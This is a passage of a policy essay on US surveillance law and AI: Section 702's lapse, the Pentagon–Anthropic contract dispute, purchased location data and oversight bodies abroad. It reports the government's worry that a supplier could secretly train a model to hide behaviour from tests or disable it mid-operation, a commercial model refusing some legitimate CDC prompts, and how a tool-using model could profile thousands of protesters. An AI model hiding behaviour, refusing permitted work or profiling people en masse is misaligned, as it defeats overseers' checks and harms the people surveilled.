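The government regards Section 702 as essential and says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Officials also credit it with helping to thwart an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. These claims are hard to check, but a programme with nearly 350,000 foreign targets who use American email and phone services is bound to produce useful intelligence.

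Defenders also argue that the searches themselves collect nothing new, because the government already has the messages. They say a search can identify an American company that foreign hackers are about to attack. It can also clear someone of suspicion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the example of a woman who shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist. A search can show that she is a different person, and even one that finds nothing can spare her a longer investigation.

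Officials oppose a warrant requirement because it would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. An agent who has just learned that a stranger is in touch with a terrorist may not yet have enough evidence to persuade a judge. Such a requirement failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

The FBI's figures partly support this position. From January 2025 it recorded the purpose of its searches. An estimated 3,934 search terms concerned suspects or other subjects of its investigations, while 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned. The FBI also held data on only about 3 per cent of targets in 2025. The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, stresses that searches fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and that staff lose access to the raw data while the FBI reviews a breach.

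But the value of spying on foreigners does not show that agents need to search for Americans without a warrant. The daily briefing could rely on Section 702 just as heavily if a judge had to approve those searches. The drop in searches also weakens the argument about delay, since judges could handle 7,413 requests more easily than three million. The best argument against requiring a warrant is that early in an investigation, an agent may have good reason for concern but little proof.

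### The law lapsed, but the collection continued

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it for 45 days at the end of April, but then could not agree on another extension. Some members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement, and the administration wanted renewal without changes.

The agencies did not have to stop collecting. Under the law's transition rules, an order that the court has already issued remains valid until it expires (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court approved the current certification for one year on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until about the same date in 2027. The approval remains secret, so the public knows its date and length only through lawmakers and the press.

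The court keeps its supervisory powers during this period, and the rules on targeting, retention and querying still apply. Companies must still hand over messages and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so. They can challenge a demand before the FISA Court, but if they lose and still refuse to comply, the court can hold them in contempt. The agencies do risk losing cooperation, as two companies warned in 2024 that they would stop cooperating if the law lapsed. However, the FISA Court had upheld similar transition rules in 2008, when an earlier statute expired.

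If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages they collect inside the United States, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025, orders requiring probable cause covered an estimated 606 targets, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. The court could not process hundreds of thousands of individual applications, so the agencies would lose most of this collection or look for it elsewhere.

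In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangered lives. Its supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two leading Democrats on intelligence, were among those pushing for a vote. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that the plan would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. Congress may therefore vote on the programme before the public and perhaps many of its own members have read what the court found wrong with it.

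### Collection that no court approves

Much American interception falls outside Section 702. Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, governs most spying on foreigners abroad when the agency also collects the messages abroad. No court approves the targets, the collection or the rules for searching the results.

The rules for searching a message can depend on where the NSA obtains it. Suppose a suspected arms dealer in Dubai emails a cousin in Chicago. If the NSA gets the message from an American email company, Section 702 applies, and the FISA Court must have approved the search rules. If the NSA copies the same message from a cable abroad, Executive Order 12333 applies. The attorney general approves the guidelines for handling the cousin's information, and the president can change the order. The annual count of US person queries does not include searches of data collected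 under the order.

The order requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible methods when they collect information about Americans, and congressional committees can ask what the agencies are doing. A 2022 order added safeguards for foreigners and a way for people in certain countries to complain. The Data Protection Review Court can issue binding decisions on those complaints, but it is part of the Justice Department and does not approve surveillance in advance.

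The FISA Court's distinction between processing and querying therefore binds agencies only for data the court supervises. If the NSA wanted an AI agent to search messages collected abroad without a human starting each search, the agency would have to follow executive rules but would not need a judge's approval.

The lapse of Section 702 could make this unsupervised collection more important. Shortly before the lapse, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. More collection abroad would be the easiest replacement legally, though not always technically. An order for warrantless collection inside the United States would face a much greater legal obstacle, because FISA still requires court approval for most collection there.

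The lapse also left some Americans with less court protection, although privacy groups had argued that Section 702 should lapse if Congress would not add a warrant requirement. Another section of FISA, which expired on the same day, had required agencies to get a court order before targeting Americans abroad with surveillance conducted overseas. For new cases, the main remaining protection appears to be the executive order's requirement that the attorney general find probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power.

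## Can the companies that supply AI and data limit what agencies do with them?

Intelligence agencies increasingly depend on commercial AI models, cloud services and data, so the companies that sell these may be able to limit how agencies use them. A contract can restrict conduct that AI law exempts and surveillance law doesn't mention. But an agency can often find another supplier, and on a classified network the company usually can't check whether the agency is complying.

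The most important test so far is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to drop two limits on how its model could be used. The outcome matters for intelligence as well as military operations because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

### Where a supplier can set limits

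A company can put limits in its contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, or monitor what customers do. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined these methods. In the commercial version of Claude, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and they don't affect the model's answers.

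Trained refusals work even when nobody is monitoring how a model is used, but they can also block legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic relied on the contract to limit how its models were used on the Pentagon's networks. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model it has delivered. If an analyst had used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

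A company that hosts an agency's data has more control. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company enforced them without a court order or an AI law. But Microsoft acted on what journalists had found, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

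### Two limits and a demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public, and by January 2026 they permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

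In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

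Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not safe for either prohibited use. The company also thought that AI changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats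 are hard to reconcile because a supply-chain risk is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that Anthropic is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

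The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the military still used Claude after the break with Anthropic, mainly through a system made by the software company Palantir, and relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran.

Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Both men had a commercial interest in their version. A clause against surveillance restricts the Pentagon more than "all lawful uses" does only if it forbids some surveillance that the law allows.

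### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had demanded a role in approving operations and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for approval of an exception to one of the two limits. If that is true, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Judge Rita Lin, who reviewed the record, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

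The memo also included a complaint that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. It is unclear from the record whether the concern was about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to models already running on Pentagon systems. The government did not rebut this evidence and changed its main argument, saying that Anthropic might secretly train the next version to behave differently. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that trust in the supplier matters, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

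This worry is reasonable in principle, since tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether its public criticism and its insistence on two limits were good reasons to expect sabotage.

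### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law, before Judge Lin in California. Its challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that can hear such cases.

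| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case |
| 27 August | California district court | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
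| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

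Lin reached the opposite conclusion in August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the company's right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond first. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. That is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

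A week later Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation in the Washington case was still in force then.

The D.C. Circuit's majority upheld that designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully, whatever the motive.

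Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers.

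The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" may do, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". But the rulings conflict on the Constitution, because Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic has petitioned the D.C. Circuit to revisit the ruling that allows this, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive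 in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, the president's memorandum NSPM-11 extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national-security agencies. They must use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The White House wants to prevent anyone from cutting off the supply chain during a conflict.

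The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The wording suggests that a single refusal is not enough to end a contract. The rule includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so a supplier can't avoid it by selling through another firm.

Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires the relationship to continue, such as for an urgent operation, testing or sharing information about threats. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

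It is less clear whether NSPM-11 prohibits usage limits like Anthropic's. The memorandum does not mention them, and an agency's promise in a contract gives the company no technical means of stopping a model. But a supplier that can end the contract when an agency breaks its promise might be able to "prevent use of" the system, at least if the agency relies on the supplier's servers or needs new versions. A cautious company will probably drop such a clause rather than test whether the memorandum prohibits it.

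If a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, and the government knows this before it accepts the model, the company has not changed anything without approval. An agency could still decide that the model is not "steerable" enough for its work, and reject it or ask for a version without the refusal.

Nguyen and Horowitz describe the policy as a way to gain leverage over companies whose models the government cannot match. Agencies offer lucrative contracts and help with security, and can threaten to terminate the contracts if those incentives fail. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to bring in the newest models from several suppliers, so that they depend less on any one company. This makes sense for an agency that needs reliable tools, but it also gives a supplier less power to impose limits.

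A company with an exceptional model may still have some bargaining power, because the government can want the model even after calling the company untrustworthy. In April 2026, within two months of Hegseth's announcement, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei.

### Should a company decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. His democratic argument is strong, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and a company could just as easily prohibit a use that most voters support. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

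But a company that declines to sell a product for a particular purpose does not stop the government from buying elsewhere. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the government's own lawyers, who often work in secret, decide first what is lawful. The Bush administration's lawyers, for example, considered its warrantless interception lawful. The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had decided how agencies may use AI for surveillance, but it has mostly legislated on testing and record-keeping.

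A company's own limits can work where the law sets none, and a company can adopt them much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But they protect only the people the company chooses. Anthropic's prohibition covered mass surveillance of Americans, so it did not protect a journalist in Berlin. A company can also abandon its limits when a contract is valuable enough. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, although it accepted severe losses to keep two.

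Enforcement is the greatest weakness of contractual limits. Suppose an agency promises not to use a model for mass surveillance, then uses it to profile everyone who attended a protest. The contract prohibits this if it defines "mass surveillance" clearly enough, but the supplier can't see the prompt and the protesters don't know about it. Even if an agency employee told the supplier, it could do little except complain, sue or end the contract, and the agency could then turn to a competitor.

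Agencies would find it harder to avoid limits that suppliers shared than limits set by one company. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, so rival companies may face pressure from their own staff. But an agency can run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. No supplier would then monitor how the agency uses it, although a licence may still set conditions.

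### The data that agencies can buy

The phrase "all lawful uses" is broad because American law lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Many phone apps share users' locations with advertising companies. When an app sells advertising space in an automated auction, it may send the phone's location and advertising ID to dozens of bidders. Data brokers collect this information, along with records of the websites people visit, and sell it to businesses and governments.

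The records often contain a device's number instead of a name, but this does little to hide the owner's identity. A phone that is at the same house every night and the same school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house.

Agencies have acknowledged some of these purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data, including data from Americans' phones, and that its staff had received permission to search the American data five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other, but not what people wrote. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

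In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling applies only when the government compels a company to hand over data, so it does not stop an agency from buying similar data on the open market. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it generally does not cover brokers. A broker can therefore sell an agency location data from a weather app, even though a phone company can't simply sell its customers' location records.

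The main remaining rules come from the executive branch itself. Executive Order 12333, which also governs most spying abroad, lets agencies collect publicly available information under the attorney general's guidelines. A 2024 policy from the Director of National Intelligence calls for extra safeguards when purchased data is sensitive. But agencies don't need a judge's approval to buy data, and the FISA Court's rules for searching intercepted messages don't apply to data they buy.

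Britain's written rules are stricter, because its warrant rules for bulk personal datasets also cover data that an agency has bought. An agency probably could not use the lighter rules for public data to avoid getting a warrant for a dataset that tracks everyone's movements.

AI makes purchased data more valuable by reducing the work needed to use it. An analyst can learn little from a file of billions of phone locations until someone connects it with other information. A language model with the right tools could look for phones that were at two demonstrations, match them to home addresses, read the owners' public posts and write a profile of each person. A team of analysts could have done this for a few suspects but not for 50,000 people, so the amount of work involved used to limit such surveillance even where the law did not.

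Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to search lawfully purchased data about Americans. This risk helps explain the disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A ban on mass surveillance could apply to such a search, while a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit it. The known purchases don't show that agencies have carried out these searches on a large scale.

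The best-known reform proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records about Americans from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Biden administration opposed the bill because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. However, private companies can't arrest anyone or put them on a watchlist, which is a reason to restrict agencies more tightly, even if it would be odd for a hedge fund to be able to study a file that the NSA could not. The United States has also since restricted sales of sensitive data to China, Russia and some other countries.

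A warrant requirement also works poorly for bulk purchases. A judge normally approves a search for evidence about a particular person, but a broker may sell the movements of millions of people in one file. An agency that needed a warrant for each person before buying the file could never buy it. Congress could instead require a warrant when an analyst searches the file for an American, but, as with intercepted messages, a model can pick out Americans whom nobody has searched for by name.

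### Suppliers' duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

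These duties still apply when an intelligence agency becomes a customer. A company that sells a model to the public has not put it on the market exclusively for national security, even if an agency also buys it. The exemption in Article 2(3) also refers to AI "systems" and does not mention general-purpose models.

However, these duties do little to limit the agency, because they require the company to examine its model but not to find out what a customer does with it. A company can't report an incident on a classified network if the agency never tells the company about it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, they should consider risks to fundamental rights. But surveillance is not among the four risks the code specifically requires them to assess, which concern weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

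It is less clear whether the duties on models apply to a model built only for intelligence agencies. The exemption refers to systems, so read literally, it leaves those duties in place. But the company could argue that it never put the model on the market, or that the duties would interfere with member states' responsibility for national security. The EU Court of Justice has not settled the question. If the company adapted the model from a public one, it would still have to comply for the public model.

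These rules neither require a company to restrict how an agency uses its model nor stop a European agency from demanding the same "all lawful uses" clause as the Pentagon. But the clause would permit less in Europe, because surveillance there must also be necessary and proportionate under the European Convention on Human Rights.

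## What would make oversight of intelligence agencies' AI enforceable?

Limits on intelligence agencies' AI are hard to enforce unless someone outside the agency can examine its systems directly and order it to stop. Suppliers can rarely see how an agency uses their models, and the FISA Court learned about the FBI's search filter only after the Justice Department had found it. Oversight bodies in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United States have very different powers to inspect agencies' systems and order them to stop.

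### What four countries' overseers can see and stop

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between two bodies. One of them, the three-member TIB, rules before the agencies act. When a minister authorises hacking, for example, the agencies can't go ahead unless the TIB finds the authorisation lawful. Two members must be experienced judges, and the third has usually been a technical specialist. The Dutch intelligence statute, as passed in 2017, also requires the TIB's approval before the agencies use automated analysis of bulk-interception records to identify people.

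The CTIVD inspects the agencies afterwards, with direct access to their systems and its own technical staff. Most of its inspection reports only make recommendations, but its complaints branch can give binding orders. In 2020 the CTIVD criticised the agencies for keeping large datasets by declaring them relevant in their entirety, although the data was mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Ministers did not fully follow its advice. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom then complained, and in June 2022 the complaints branch ordered the agencies to delete five datasets. The committee's view of the law had hardly changed since 2020, but the complaints branch could compel the agencies to comply.

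Since July 2024 a temporary law has moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD when the agencies investigate states that run offensive cyber programmes. The CTIVD can halt such an operation or order the agencies to destroy data, and ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The government wanted the change because foreign hackers switch servers faster than the TIB could approve new requests. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan because it weakened the check before an intrusion. Both positions also apply to AI. Some of a model's faults appear only in use, which supports review during an operation, but a review at that stage can't prevent the first intrusion.

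Germany created its Independent Control Council after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the BND's foreign surveillance lacked adequate supervision. Six judges from its highest courts approve the BND's bulk interception in advance, and their decisions are binding. A second branch of the council inspects the work afterwards and can take disputes to the judges. The council has access to BND premises and to computer systems that the BND alone controls. The constitutional court had also required it to have technical expertise. But its binding powers cover the BND's technical surveillance abroad, not the domestic intelligence service. Its regular reports go to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely the judges examine the BND's software.

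Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has the widest remit of these bodies. It can review national-security work anywhere in the federal government and demand any document except cabinet secrets, though it has complained that the Communications Security Establishment selected documents for it instead of letting it search the agency's systems. It has a technology directorate and has begun a review of how Canada's security bodies use and govern AI. However, NSIRA can only make findings and recommendations. When an early review found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had used commercial location data without a warrant and might have breached the constitution, NSIRA could report this to the minister but couldn't order the service to stop. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, has binding power over some ministerial authorisations,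 but not over an agency's choice of AI model.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counter-terrorism programmes. Its members can see classified material, and its only remaining member, Beth Williams, has said its staff include technologists. The board can't stop a programme, but its advice has sometimes mattered. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no proper legal basis, and Congress ended that collection the following year.

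Few oversight bodies have published anything about intelligence agencies' AI. New Zealand's Inspector-General has produced the most direct review. The CTIVD came close in 2022, when it examined software that automatically searches public and leaked sources and concluded that the law contained too few safeguards for such tools. PCLOB examined the FBI's counter-terrorism work in November 2025. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, reported that the tools included Clearview AI's face recognition and that the review disclosed for the first time that the bureau used commercially available data. The review also found that the FBI did not use the real-time location data that phone companies can supply.

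### How the American board lost its quorum

By the time of the FBI review, only one of PCLOB's five seats was filled. On 21 January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused and lost their posts. They sued in February, alleging that the removals were meant to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

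Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the removals were illegal. If the president could remove members at will, Walton wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. The D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that the members report only to the president, that he can normally remove such officers at will, and that Congress had not clearly provided otherwise.

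The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices held, six to three, that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but they preserved protection for Federal Reserve governors (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). The PCLOB case was apparently still open in November, when James (2026) urged the court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Even a victory would not restore the quorum, because the board needs three members and would have only two. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could have stayed no later than January 2026.

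Without a quorum, the board can't open new projects, expand existing ones or issue reports in its own name, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The need for FISA Section 702 reform is greater than ever*. As long as one member remains, its staff can still publish under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they released PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which praised the programme and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called the report comprehensive and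 a strong case for renewal.

The board's staff still criticise the agencies. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little influence on where the bureau put its resources. The board's weakness is that the president can remove its only remaining member at will, and it has no member from the other party to dissent or demand a new inquiry.

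*Guardrails for Democracy* (Starr, 2026) argues that Congress should build on the laws it passed after President Nixon's abuses, such as the Privacy Act of 1974. But the Supreme Court's ruling makes it hard to protect an overseer inside the executive branch, even with a clearly worded statute. It might be safer to assign oversight to the Government Accountability Office, which belongs to Congress, or to technical staff employed by the FISA Court. Congress can give its own auditors access to classified systems, but it probably can't let them issue binding orders to an agency. The FISA Court can issue such orders, within the limits of the cases before it.

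### A public inventory that told the public little

The Department of Homeland Security runs American border and immigration enforcement. Much of that work is unclassified, so the department must publish an annual inventory of its AI uses and follow stricter rules for "high-impact" ones. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

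One problem is that public AI inventories can omit uses. Earlier auditors found that DHS had omitted 66 uses on its internal list from the public one without formally justifying the omissions, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Records that campaigners obtained in court showed that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23 (Lawfare). Some omissions may have been lawful, but readers of the public list could not know that anything was missing.

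The department also decides which of its tools count as high-impact. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counted 238 uses, 55 of them high-impact. Another 49 belonged to categories that the rules presume to be high-impact, but the department determined that they were not, so almost half of the 104 uses that would otherwise have faced the stricter rules avoided them. In 2024, the department similarly reduced the share of its uses that it classed as affecting safety or rights from 33 per cent to 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

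One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that ICE officers can find people to deport. The department's reason is that officers check the leads before acting, so the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. An officer may well reject a wrong address, but the software has already influenced which addresses she considers. If human review were always enough, hardly any intelligence software would count as high-impact, since an analyst nearly always reads the results.

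Even a complete inventory entry can be uninformative. The department lists Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints, as high-impact. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, it said it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results or error rate. ICE also states in its entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app. FedScoop reported in July that the department had posted a revised inventory months after a deadline of 3 April 2026.

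The Government Accountability Office had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. Its auditors checked whether the department had filled in the fields. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether a reader could judge a system's risks, which a complete form may not allow. The inventory still gave critics the information they needed to argue about how the department classified ELITE. But it may not help the people most affected. The inventory covers a score that ICE uses in deciding whether to release someone from detention, and the department doesn't tell the detainee or their lawyer the result, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*.

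### Registers, logs and inspectors

An intelligence agency can't publish an inventory of its AI systems, but it could give a cleared overseer a classified register. Each entry would state what a system does, which data it reads, who supplied it and how the agency tested it. Journalists can't expose omissions from a secret register, so it needs legal force. The law could forbid an agency to run or pay for an unregistered system. The overseer, not the agency, would decide which entries need closer scrutiny, and could compare the register with contracts and installed software.

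Agencies would object that the register gives foreign spies a single target. A country can reduce this risk by keeping the register on the agency's premises and letting inspectors read it there. The agency needs such a register anyway to know which systems to repair when someone finds a flaw.

Secrecy owed to foreign partners is harder to handle, because an agency may treat its own country's overseer as a third party that must not see an ally's secrets. If a Dutch agency used an American model to sort American intercepts, its American partner might reduce cooperation once inspectors asked to see the system. In its 2020 ruling, Germany's constitutional court required the government to arrange its agreements so that oversight bodies no longer count as third parties. That is the right principle, since an agency could otherwise escape scrutiny by using a partner's tool. But a small country can't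 force a powerful ally to accept it, and may have to exclude the ally's most sensitive sources from inspection.

An overseer could use logs to see how an agency uses a system after registering it. Existing logs usually record what an analyst types. A log for automated searches would also need to record the model's version, the datasets it searched, the number of people it returned and whose information appeared on a screen. Such a log would have recorded the use of the FBI's filter whether or not the bureau called each click a query. The overseer should receive its own copy that the agency cannot edit. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that Congress and the FISA Court are otherwise "wholly dependent" on the Justice Department and the agencies for accurate reports. It also reports that the FBI's director has dismantled the internal office that audited the bureau's compliance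 with Section 702.

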